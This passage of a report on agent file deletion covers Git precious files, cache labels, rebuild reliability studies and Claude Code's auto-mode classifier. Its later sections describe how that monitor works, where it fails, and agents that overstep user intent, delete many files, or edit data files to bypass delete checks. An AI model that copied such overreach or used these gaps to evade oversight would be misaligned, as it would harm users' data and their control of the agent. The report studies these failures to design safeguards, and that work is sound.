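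The label also would not stop `rm -rf` by itself, since `rm` is not part of Git and doesn't read the ignore list. A harness would mainly use the label to look up protected files before running a deletion, and the design includes a query for this, `git ls-files --ignored=precious`. But the existing machine-readable formats of `git status` would still mark precious files as ordinary ignored ones, so that old scripts could parse the output. Newren accepted a small risk that such a script would delete a precious file, and a harness that relied on the old formats would run the same risk.

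Users also can't always protect a file through their private ignore list because, as Thiel noted, patterns in a project's `.gitignore` override those in the private list. If a kernel developer wrote `$.config` privately, the project's `.*` would still make the file trashable. Only someone who can change the project's list could protect it. Attributes would have allowed private overrides, but Git would have had to look up every ignored path in a second place.

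### Which mistake should an older Git make?

Much of the discussion of Newren's document was about the dollar sign. Phillip Wood had suggested a special comment, `#(keep)`, on the line above an ordinary pattern, and Hamano at first preferred this because it left room for other labels later. Newren objected that the notation also affects how older versions of Git treat the file. An older Git skips the comment and treats the file as an ordinary ignored file, which is expendable. It reads `$.config` as the name of a file that begins with a dollar sign, so it treats `.config` as untracked.

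An older Git might destroy a file marked with the comment, or add one marked with the dollar sign to the project's history. Newren thought destroying the file was much worse, because a developer can notice an unwanted file before committing it, before sending the commit to a server, or during review, but has no such chance after Git has overwritten the only copy. Wood replied that review is probably too late for a password. Hamano expected projects to wait until their members had upgraded, so that few people would have either problem. He was also concerned about projects that already ignored such files. Their members knew to be careful with `git clean`, but after a switch to the dollar sign they might accidentally commit the files, a mistake they weren't used to guarding against.

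Thiel wanted to allow both notations, one for files like `.config` and the other for files like `.env`. Newren found that the dollar sign could serve both purposes. In an ignore list the last matching line takes effect, so a project can write `.env` on one line and `$.env` on the next. New versions of Git apply the second line, and older versions apply the first. The table shows what an older Git would do with each notation if no other pattern matches the file.

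| Command in an older Git | `#(keep)` above `.env` | `$.env` alone | `.env`, then `$.env` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git add .` | Skips | **Adds** | Skips |
| Checkout of a branch that tracks `.env` | **Overwrites** | Stops | **Overwrites** |
| `git clean -f` | Keeps | **Deletes** | Keeps |
| `git clean -fX` | **Deletes** | Keeps | **Deletes** |
| `git clean -fx` | **Deletes** | **Deletes** | **Deletes** |

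According to the manual, `git clean -f` deletes untracked files and spares ignored ones, as the third row shows, though several participants described it as a danger to ignored files. Marking a file with only the dollar sign would therefore expose it to `git clean -f`. Newren's argument is stronger for checkout and merge, which, unlike `git clean`, offer no preview of what they will destroy. The kernel's list would behave as the last column shows even with only `$.config` added, since an older Git would still match `.config` against `.*`.

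Hamano tentatively accepted the dollar sign in January 2024. Any harness that finds a label it doesn't recognize must also decide how to treat the data. If it only has to decide whether to allow a deletion, it is safest to treat the data as irreplaceable, because a wrong guess leads to one unnecessary prompt. Git has no equally safe default for secrets, because protecting a secret file from deletion may make it easier to publish.

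### What Git has adopted

Git still did not support precious files in late 2026. Newren and Hamano confirmed in July 2025 that nobody had implemented them, and Newren said the proposal was waiting for someone to push it forward. In January 2026, in the thread *Idea regarding GIT*, carlson (2026) still referred to a precious attribute as hypothetical. Git's documentation for version 2.55, released in June 2026, gives the dollar sign no special meaning in an ignore list, and the draft release notes for Git 2.56 do not mention the feature.

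The amount of work probably explains much of the delay. Newren warns in the document that Git still wrongly deletes even untracked files in a few places, years after developers set out to protect them, and that precious files would probably have the same problem. Newren describes `git stash`, which sets unfinished changes aside, as especially hard to fix.

Thiel did build the feature into Gitoxide, a separate implementation of Git. The code that classifies files took months, and adding a `gix clean` command that spares precious files then took two days. GitoxideLabs' *gix-ignore v0.11.0* calls the feature experimental. Thiel uses the two-line form in Gitoxide's own ignore lists. Anyone who runs ordinary Git on such a project gets the behaviour in the last column above, so a `$` in an ignore list does not yet mean the file is safe.

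carlson suggested a different remedy for local settings. A project can commit a template and a script that fills it in, and Git can run the script after each checkout. The settings then become largely regenerable, although any passwords still have to come from somewhere else. carlson also observed that a file someone wants to keep today may need replacing tomorrow, for instance when the software requires a new setting, and Git has no way to know when that happens.

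### Labels from the program that creates the data

People who write ignore lists are usually thinking about what to commit. Several other conventions leave the labelling to the developer of the program that creates the data, who is in a better position to know whether the program can create it again.

| Label | Who sets it | Who or what relies on it | If irreplaceable data gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
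| `.gitignore` entry | The project's developers, or a user privately | Checkout, merge, `git clean` | Git may overwrite or delete it |
| `/var/cache` | The application's developer | Administrators freeing disk space | An administrator deletes it |
| `XDG_CACHE_HOME` | The developer puts data there; the user can move the folder | Users and clean-up tools | A clean-up deletes it |
| `CACHEDIR.TAG` | The program that creates the folder | Backup programs | Backups omit it |
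| Apple's Caches folder | The app's developer | The operating system and its backups | The system may delete it, and no backup exists |

On Linux desktops, the `XDG_CACHE_HOME` setting is roughly the single-user equivalent of the system-wide `/var/cache`. It holds the path of a folder for non-essential data, and if the user hasn't set it, programs use `.cache` in the home directory. "Non-essential" is a weaker guarantee than "regenerable", since a program may work without a record that its user would miss.

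A program can mark a cache folder in any location by putting a file named `CACHEDIR.TAG` in it. The file must begin with a fixed string of 43 characters. Cargo, the build tool for Rust, tags its output folder this way, and the archiving program `tar` has an option to skip the contents of tagged folders. The tag covers everything in the folder, including anything a developer has saved there by hand. If a backup leaves out those files, the gap can go unnoticed for a long time because the originals are still in place.

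By contrast, Apple's rules for iPhone and iPad apps reserve backed-up storage for data that the user created or that the app cannot recreate. Everything else goes in places such as Caches, which the system can clear when space runs short. The offline-maps app in the first section didn't fit this scheme. Apple later let developers exclude individual files from backup without putting them in Caches, which separated "needs no backup" from "safe to delete". A harness should make the same distinction. When deciding whether to delete something, it should give less weight to a `CACHEDIR.TAG`, which was designed for backups.

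All of these labels are ordinary files, folders or settings, so an agent may be able to change them. An agent that adds `data/` to `.gitignore` to shorten the output of `git status` also makes any untracked files in that folder expendable, perhaps without anyone noticing. The specification for `CACHEDIR.TAG` warns that an intruder could tag an important folder to keep it out of the backups. A harness can guard against both problems by recording the labels before the agent starts and ignoring any that the agent adds. For `.gitignore`, the last commit that a person reviewed is already such a record.

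## Whether build outputs and dependencies can in fact be rebuilt

Git's ignore list doesn't record how to rebuild the files it names, but build systems do record this, because they use those instructions on every run. If a system has a record of the inputs and the command that produced a file (the file's provenance), and the inputs still exist, it can infer that the file is regenerable without anyone labeling it. The inference is wrong if the command no longer works, and several large studies have measured how often that happens.

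### What make deletes on its own

Make is a program from the 1970s that builds software by following the rules in a file called a makefile. Each rule names a target (the file to produce), its prerequisites (the files it depends on) and a recipe (the commands that produce it). One rule might produce `app` from `main.o` and `parser.o`, and another might produce `main.o` from `main.c`. The rules form a dependency graph that leads from each output back to files no rule can produce, usually handwritten source. When a prerequisite is newer than its target, make runs the recipe again.

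Make also has built-in rules, which it can join into a chain. In an example from GNU's *Chained Rules*, a program called Yacc turns a grammar file, `n.y`, into C code, `n.c`, and a compiler turns that into `n.o`. If `n.c` does not exist and the makefile never mentions it, make treats it as an intermediate file. It creates `n.c`, compiles it, deletes it and prints the `rm` command it used. This step is about as safe as automatic deletion can be, because make has just run the recipe successfully and deletes only files that did not exist before the run, so it never removes a copy that somebody has edited.

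A developer can stop make from deleting a file by listing it under the special target `.PRECIOUS`. According to GNU's *Special Built-in Target Names*, make then keeps the file even if it is an intermediate file that is no longer needed, or if someone interrupts its recipe halfway. Normally make deletes a half-written target, because its recent timestamp would make it look up to date. A related target, `.SECONDARY`, only prevents the automatic deletion of intermediates. "Precious" means something different here than in Git's discussions. A precious file in make has a recipe, and the developer just prefers to keep it, so a harness shouldn't conclude from the label that the file is irreplaceable.

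Make's graph describes how make would produce a file, which may not be how the existing copy was made. If a developer fixes a bug directly in `n.c` and someone later changes `n.y`, make regenerates `n.c` with Yacc and overwrites the fix. The graph also contains only the prerequisites that developers listed, which rarely include the compiler.

### Nectar: deleting data and recomputing it on demand

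Gunda, Ravindranath and colleagues (2010) describe *Nectar*, a system that records what actually ran. They deployed it on a 240-machine research cluster at Microsoft. Nectar divides data into primary datasets, such as logs of searches and clicks, and derived datasets, which programs compute from primary or other derived data. It never deletes primary datasets automatically. It can delete any derived dataset and rerun the program if someone needs the result.

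When a program finishes, Nectar stores the program permanently and puts the result in a data store of its own. It also computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the program or the contents of its inputs change. The user's file holds only a key for looking up the result. If the result is gone when the user opens the file, Nectar reruns the program. If the program's inputs are gone too, it works backwards through earlier programs until it reaches data that still exists. The programs take up little room, which Gunda and colleagues estimate at less than a terabyte a year for a data centre that runs 1,000 jobs a day.

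Nectar can rely on these records because users can create derived datasets only by running a program and cannot edit them by hand. An analyser traces all the application code that a program might call and includes it in the fingerprint. A developer's laptop has no such restrictions, so an agent can edit a compiled file or a downloaded package.

When disk space runs low, Nectar calculates a ratio for each derived dataset and deletes those with the highest:

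**(S × ΔT) / (N × M)**

Nectar deletes datasets with the highest ratio (S × ΔT) / (N × M) first, where S is the dataset's size, ΔT the time since it was last used, N the number of times it has been used, and M the machine time it took to compute. Suppose a 200-gigabyte summary took 5 machine-hours to compute and has been used twice, most recently 250 days ago. Its ratio is 200 × 250 / (2 × 5), or 5,000. If it had taken 2,000 machine-hours, the ratio would be 12.5, and Nectar would delete many other datasets first. New datasets don't have a useful history yet, so Nectar protects them from deletion for a while.

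This ratio includes the resources a rebuild needs but, unlike the expected-loss rule in the first section, leaves out the chance that the rebuild fails, so Nectar in effect sets r to 1. Nectar also ranks datasets against each other to free a given amount of space, whereas a permission rule must determine whether a particular deletion is acceptable.

Nectar could potentially have deleted about half of the 109 terabytes of derived data on the research cluster, because nobody had opened that half in the previous 250 days. Gunda and colleagues also used logs of 33,182 jobs on 25 production clusters to simulate reusing stored results, and estimated that Nectar would save 35,078 machine-hours a day, equivalent to about 1,461 machines running around the clock. In a direct test on the research cluster, a program that finds the ten most common words in a large set of documents needed 16 minutes of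 machine time instead of nearly 22 hours, because Nectar had kept the result of an earlier, similar analysis. But the storage figure is an estimate based on when people last opened files, and the evaluation does not report how often Nectar had to rebuild a deleted dataset or whether any rebuild failed.

Nectar's records also leave out the operating system's libraries, on the assumption that every machine has the same ones. That assumption is reasonable for one cluster run by one team, but much less so for a project that someone reopens three years later on a new laptop.

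### How often old recipes still work

A rebuild can fail, produce different output, or produce a bit-for-bit identical file. If it fails and no copy survives, the original was irreplaceable, even if it was recorded as regenerable. If the file is identical, the deletion only wasted time. Different output is harder to judge. A developer who wants a working program may not care that it contains a new timestamp, but one tracing a crash in last month's release may need the exact file.

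The best results come from Nix, a package manager whose recipes specify every input and whose builds run in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) ran 709,816 builds from 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection, dated between 2017 and 2023. More than 99.6% of packages built in every snapshot. The share with identical output ranged from 69% to 91%, apart from a drop in June 2020. An update to pip, Python's package installer, had changed how it compiled files, so only 6% of Python packages in that snapshot had identical output, though nearly all still built. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2024) reports an earlier test that rebuilt 99.94% of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old snapshot.

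In the 2025 study, the source code and build environment for every package came from Nix's official cache, even if the original website had disappeared. The study therefore measured how well rebuilding works when all the inputs have been kept, and did not test whether they survive.

Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, an Android app store that compiles apps from source. F-Droid had once rebuilt all of them with identical results. This time, 83.7% still built, and 94% of the successful builds were again identical. Missing dependencies accounted for about 76% of the failures and missing source code for another 10%. Without those two problems, about 98% would have built, assuming nothing else had gone wrong with the affected apps. Missing inputs caused far more problems than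 changes in the tools, although Nanni and colleagues limited the effect of tool changes by recreating four generations of F-Droid's build environment, which few developers would do.

Rebuilding was less reliable for container images, which package a program with the system files it needs and are built from a recipe called a Dockerfile. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) retried 5,298 image builds that had succeeded in the second half of 2023, and 72% still worked less than two years later. The installed software could be compared for 1,096 of the rebuilt images, and only 70 had the same version of every package. In half of the 1,096, at least 22.6% of the packages differed in version. Most differences were small updates, but only 406 images kept the same major version of every package, and a new major version is more likely to break something.

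In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build an image twice in a row from each of 2,000 software projects on GitHub, so almost nothing had time to change between builds. 56% of the projects produced an image, and only 2.7% of those produced the same image both times.

| Study | Software | Age of the original build | Still builds | Identical output, among successful builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
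| Malka and colleagues, Nix | 709,816 package builds | About 1 to 7 years | Over 99.6% | Mostly 69–91% |
| Nanni and colleagues | 18,904 Android app versions | Up to about 7 years | 83.7% | 94% |
| Malka and colleagues, Docker | 5,298 container images | Under 2 years | 72% | 4 images, comparing file contents only |
| Solarin | 2,000 projects with a Dockerfile | None; two builds in a row | 56% | 2.7% |

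The samples differ too much for a ranking. The first three contain only software that had built before, while Solarin's failures include download errors, timeouts, and projects that may never have built.

Notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, are a particular risk because their outputs look much like build products. *FlowBook* (2026) cites a study by Pimentel and colleagues of 1.4 million notebooks on GitHub, of which 4% gave identical results when rerun. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), 2 of 19 notebooks ran fully and gave the expected results, and 11 failed because data files were missing. An agent that deletes a folder of charts because it assumes a notebook in the project can regenerate them may well be deleting the only copies.

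In the first section's example, the harness could let an agent delete a dependency folder only if the chance of a successful rebuild was at least about 97%. Of the three groups of software known to have built before, only the Nix packages meet that threshold. That comparison is too harsh for a project someone is working on now, since it probably built last week. If the Docker builds stopped working at a steady rate and 28% had failed after 21 months, about 1.5% would fail each month, and the chance of a successful rebuild would fall below 97% roughly two months after the last successful build. Real failures are surely less regular, but the date of a project's last successful build is much better evidence than the existence of a recipe alone.

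### Why rebuilds fail or change

The best-known withdrawal of a package was on 22 March 2016, when Azer Koçulu, a JavaScript developer, removed 273 packages from npm's public registry after losing a dispute over the package name `kik`. One was `left-pad`, which many thousands of projects used, often without their developers' knowledge, because another package depended on it. According to npm, hundreds of builds a minute began to fail. Within ten minutes another developer had published a replacement that worked the same way, as version 1.0.0. Many builds kept failing because a package in their dependency chains required exactly version 0.0.3. npm restored that version from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours.

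Specifying exact versions protects a project against unexpected changes, but the project cannot accept a substitute when one of those versions disappears. In this report's terms, `left-pad` was recoverable rather than regenerable, because npm had a copy from which to restore it.

npm has since made removal harder. Under the rules that npm (2020) introduced, the owner of a package more than 72 hours old can remove it without help only if no other package in the public registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner. npm had earlier illustrated a gap in this kind of protection with an imaginary consultancy whose private applications use a package called `superfoo`. Private projects don't count as dependents, so a company can still lose an obscure package that only it uses.

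Dependencies without a fixed version cause the opposite problem, in which the build works but gives a different result. A JavaScript project typically lists a range of acceptable versions, such as "11.1.0 or any later 11.x". The package manager selects one and records it in a lockfile, along with the versions of all indirect dependencies. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,859 open-source projects and found that 81.4% had committed a lockfile. The share was 99.7% for Go projects but only 0.9% for those using Gradle, a Java build tool that creates a lockfile only if a developer asks for one.

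Fixing versions does not by itself ensure that software can be rebuilt. Malka and colleagues tested common advice for writing Dockerfiles, including advice to fix versions, and found that following it explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built.

Old software may also need old tools. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) excludes 9,943 of 34,141 versions of Java projects because they date from outdated releases of Java or of Maven, another build tool, and give wrong results with current ones. Reinstalling old versions doesn't always help. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026), restoring each notebook's dependencies to the versions available when its author submitted it reduced from 1,271 to 972 the number that ran without errors and reproduced their results, partly because the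 old environments were hard to recreate.

Some builds produce different output every time, even with the same inputs and tools. Many programs write the date into their output, and some use random numbers without a fixed seed, the starting value that determines the sequence. Of the differing images that Solarin examined, all had different timestamps or similar metadata, 20% had different compiled files, and 9.4% contained random or otherwise unpredictable data.

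Hand edits are the most awkward cause of failed rebuilds, because nothing appears to go wrong. Suppose an agent fixes a bug by changing a file inside `node_modules`, and a later agent deletes the folder and reinstalls the packages. The lockfile is correct, the registry works and every package arrives intact, but the bug returns because the fix existed only in the deleted folder.

### Model checkpoints

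If the first section's three-day checkpoint came from eight machines, another training run needs 576 machine-hours, or $1,152 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. With that section's figures, the expected-loss rule lets an agent delete a file without asking only if rebuilding it takes 12.5 minutes or less. (This counts a minute of waiting as a minute lost, which is too strict if the developer has other work to do.)

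Nectar's ratio accounts sensibly for the machine time needed to rebuild a file. Suppose the checkpoint takes up 20 gigabytes, took 576 hours of machine time to produce, and has been loaded five times, most recently 30 days ago. Its ratio is 20 × 30 / (5 × 576), or about 0.21. One gigabyte of compiled output that took six minutes of machine time and has been used 20 times, most recently yesterday, has a ratio of 0.5, so Nectar would delete the compiled output first. The ratio works less well for a checkpoint that finished training overnight and that nobody has loaded yet. That checkpoint may be the most valuable file on the machine, but only Nectar's temporary protection for new data would prevent its deletion.

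The time needed to rebuild a checkpoint also depends on which other checkpoints survive. Training programs often save one every few hours and can resume from any of them. If the three-day run saved one every six hours, losing only the last means repeating six hours of training, but losing the whole folder means repeating all three days. A harness should therefore estimate the rebuild time for a command as a whole, not file by file.

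Retraining also rarely reproduces the same model. Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order. Even with the same seed, parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The new model may be as good on average, but measurements of the old one don't describe it exactly.

### What a harness could check first

Before an agent deletes a dependency folder, the harness can look for a lockfile. It should also confirm that the lockfile matches the project's list of dependencies. Gamage and colleagues point out that `npm install` silently overrides a lockfile that conflicts with the list, whereas `npm ci` stops with an error. The check has to cover everything the command would delete. Developers often fix a broken installation by running `rm -rf node_modules package-lock.json`, which removes the record of exact versions along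 with the packages. Even a correct lockfile only identifies the packages, so a rebuild still has to get them from somewhere else.

Next, the harness can contact the registry, and it should request the details of each exact version in the lockfile, which is quick even for several hundred packages. Testing only the connection isn't enough, since npm's registry was running throughout the `left-pad` incident. The version check would still miss a package that disappears before the rebuild, as well as downloads that installation scripts make from other websites. For a private registry, the harness must test the login that the rebuild will use, which may not be the agent's.

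The harness can detect hand edits by recording a fingerprint of every output file right after a build and comparing fingerprints before a deletion. Modification times are easier to check but less reliable, because some copy commands, such as `cp -p`, preserve the old time. A file with no recorded fingerprint probably didn't come from the build, so the harness should treat it as irreplaceable.

Unmodified output can still be impossible to reproduce if its inputs have changed. Suppose a developer compiles a working program on Monday and rewrites the uncommitted source on Tuesday. The compiled program is unchanged, but a rebuild would produce Tuesday's version. The harness therefore needs to fingerprint the inputs too, as Nectar does, and preferably the compiler.

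The date of the last successful build helps to detect missing tools and other gradual decay, but only if that build started from scratch. Make and most later build systems reuse outputs that are already up to date, so a project can build successfully every day for a year without downloading any packages.

The most reliable check is a trial rebuild in an empty folder with caches turned off. If it succeeds, the developer has a working replacement before the agent deletes anything. Comparing the rebuilt folder with the original would also reveal hand edits, but only if the build normally produces identical output each time, which is common for Nix packages and rare for containers. A trial rebuild makes sense for a folder that takes five minutes to restore, but for a checkpoint that took three days to train, the trial would take as long as replacing the checkpoint after a deletion, so the harness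 should ask a person or make a copy instead.

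## Claude Code's auto mode

A harness can also have a second language model review the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code has offered this since March 2026 in its "auto mode", where the second model is called the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the built-in default for new terminal sessions on every plan, so many developers probably use it without having chosen it.

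The documentation does not describe any check of whether a rebuild would work. The rules rely on evidence that is easier to get, such as whether a file is older than the session or whether Git has a copy.

### The order of checks

Each action goes through a fixed series of steps, and the first one that applies decides what happens:

1. The harness applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules.
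2. It allows actions that only read data, along with edits that the agent's file tools make inside the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.

If the classifier blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

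There are exceptions at each step. Auto mode suspends any allow rule that would let an agent run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python*)`, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. Edits to certain protected paths, such as the `.git` folder, go to the classifier even though these paths are inside the project.

The harness also checks for `rm` commands that target "critical paths", the documentation's term for locations that include the root of the disk, the user's home directory and the project folder. No allow rule can approve such a command, and by default the classifier doesn't review it. In a terminal, the harness asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This should stop an agent that targets the home directory by mistake when trying to delete a file named `~`, as in the first section's case. According to the documentation,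 the check can miss some commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out results protects the classifier from hostile text in files and web pages, but it also hides useful facts. If an agent lists a folder's contents and then deletes the folder, the classifier receives the delete command but not the list.

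Auto mode decides whether to block an action in two stages. A quick yes-or-no pass errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower pass, in which the model reasons before answering. Some rules are absolute, such as the ban on sending private data to outsiders, but a listed exception or a specific request from the user can override the rules against destructive actions. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the history on a server. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

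### Rules that stand in for regenerability

The most important substitute is a file's age. Auto mode generally allows deletions inside the project folder but blocks "irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session". Presumably this is because an agent can remake what it made an hour ago, whereas an older file may be the user's own work. The rule suits scratch files and test output. The classifier can often apply it because the tool calls it receives include many of the commands that created new files.

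The rule fails when something new is hard to replace. If an agent trains a model overnight, the checkpoint is from the current session but takes as long to replace as an old one. A file's path can also be newer than its contents. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, a page that offers safety scripts for Claude Code, lists an incident in which the agent moved files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder. The user lost about 1,500 files, or 50 gigabytes. A classifier has to trace the files back through the move to judge such a deletion correctly.

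The opposite error is to protect old data that nobody needs. `node_modules` and compiled programs usually predate the session, and only the word "irreversibly" distinguishes them from `.env`. The classifier therefore still has to judge, largely from a name in a command, whether someone could rebuild the data. It will surely recognise `node_modules`, but a folder called `out` or `data` is much harder to judge.

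A second rule lets the agent install packages that the project's files already list. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reprinted the original wording in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It withdraws the permission if the agent has changed the list during the session, and it excludes package names that the agent chose itself. Together with the permission for local deletions, this rule often lets an agent delete `node_modules` and reinstall it without a prompt.

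The list is good evidence that the project's developers wanted a package, but weaker evidence that the same version can be downloaded again. It may give a range of versions, and it doesn't record a fix that somebody made by hand inside the folder. The rule also doesn't require the harness to contact the registry before the deletion. Willison pointed out that the rule offers no protection if an attacker publishes a malicious version within the accepted range. The rule can also delay an agent that needs a harmless tool the project has never listed.

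Anthropic's justification for allowing edits inside the project is that they are "reviewable via version control". This is true for committed source code, because Git can show the change and restore the earlier version. If a file has uncommitted changes, Git has only the last committed version. Suppose the user writes ten lines and the agent removes them before the user commits them. The lines are then in neither the last commit nor the current file, so comparing the two doesn't show that they existed.

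Ignored files have even less protection, since Git neither stores them nor reports changes to them. In the example project, an agent could overwrite the passwords in `.env` with placeholders, and neither the classifier nor Git would detect the change. The documentation's list of protected files includes `.envrc`, a file of shell settings, but not `.env`. Restoring the passwords would require a copy stored elsewhere.

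The fourth substitute is a real check of the project's state. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard` or `rm -rf`, the harness runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. This works well for `git reset --hard`, which discards changes to tracked files, but less well for `rm -rf`, which can also delete ignored files. `git status` omits ignored files by default, and the documentation does not mention them. In the example project, `git status` can therefore show no changes even though `.env`, the test database and the checkpoint are present.

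Git's `--ignored` option would list those three, but also `node_modules` and the compiled output, so the classifier would still have to tell the three apart from the rest. The check may also sometimes make the classifier too cautious, because an unfinished edit to a help page counts as uncommitted work even though deleting the compiled output would not affect that edit.

Two narrower rules concern deletions whose extent is unclear. The first blocks an agent from clearing `/tmp` or a shared cache folder by wildcard or by age, though the agent may delete a file there by its specific path. This is stricter than the convention for `/var/cache`, which lets an administrator delete anything, but it makes sense on a shared machine, where another person's job may be using a cached file. The second blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` when the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can avoid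 this block by writing out the path, which also makes the command easier for a person to check.

### Allowing a folder by name

Some users prefer a fixed rule to a model's judgment. Claude Code can run a user's own script, called a hook, before each tool call. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* supplies a hook that blocks any command containing `rm` with the recursive option, followed by a target that begins with `/`, `~`, `$HOME` or `..`. The installer's self-test confirms that the hook blocks `rm -rf /` and allows `rm -rf node_modules`.

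The hook costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. But its pattern doesn't contain the name `node_modules`. The command passes because the target starts with none of the four prefixes, and the same is true of many targets that nobody can rebuild:

| Command | Hook's decision | Usual status of the target |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf node_modules` | Allows | Regenerable |
| `rm -rf /home/ana/app/node_modules` | **Blocks** | Regenerable |
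| `rm -rf src` | **Allows** | Irreplaceable if uncommitted |
| `rm -rf .git` | **Allows** | Irreplaceable unless pushed |
| `rm -r -f ~` | **Allows** | Mostly irreplaceable without a backup |

Decisions that don't fit the target are in bold. The last command deletes the home directory, as `rm -rf ~` does, but the pattern doesn't match it because the two options are written separately. The hook guards against a few catastrophic commands and can't be used to determine whether data can be regenerated.

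A user can also explicitly allow the deletion of one folder with a rule such as `Bash(rm -rf node_modules)`. Auto mode keeps narrow allow rules like this one, and the harness applies them before the classifier runs. Anthropic warns that such a rule can let through an argument its author didn't anticipate. For instance, the rule would also match `rm -rf node_modules src` if it ended with an asterisk. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but it delays each command.

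Many people write far broader rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off altogether.

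### Anthropic's own evaluations

Anthropic has published two sets of results for auto mode, both from tests it designed or commissioned. The first, from March 2026, used its employees' sessions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the slower stage removes most of the needless interruptions.

Anthropic also collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out damage that nobody noticed.

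In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Better labels for irreplaceable data would not have prevented that mistake. A user may want to delete irreplaceable files, so a classifier that identifies them correctly must still determine whether the user agreed to lose them.

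By August, the company's reported approval rate for permission prompts had risen from 93% to 97%. Most of those prompts were surely for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they look harder at proposals they can understand. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to the incidents in 80 of their 290 reports, and uninformative prompts contributed in 31.

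To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

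The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both. Having a person check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, and would have required many more prompts. Testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

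These figures reduce the savings calculated in the first section. Deleting a day's uncommitted work had an expected loss of 9.6 minutes, and a prompt that caught 45% of mistakes saved 4.3 of them. A prompt that catches 13.6% saves about 1.3 minutes, and one that catches 5% saves 0.48. Both are still more than the quarter of a minute the prompt takes. But at a 13.6% catch rate, a prompt is only worth showing when the expected loss is above about 1.8 minutes, which rules out the unidentified item on the ignore list, with its expected loss of 1.04 minutes.

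A classifier that catches 89% of mistakes would save 8.5 of the 9.6 minutes. That is probably optimistic for this kind of loss, because the study used clearly dangerous commands, and an `rm` command in a project folder often looks routine. But the rate for people may be too low, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0, for a fully reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database rated 7. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the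 user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The auto-mode rate was lower at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Those are shares of flagged sessions, and the article doesn't give the share of all sessions that were flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The experiment with testers is better evidence because it gave both the same commands.

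### Tests by other researchers

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates, mostly on tasks designed to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for operations work, such as restarting services or deleting old files. The requests made the user's goal clear but not its limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits.

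Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the command-line tool that an agent expected was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying data files instead, which let it delete records without issuing a delete command. This was most common in tasks that involved cleaning up build artifacts and similar files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far.

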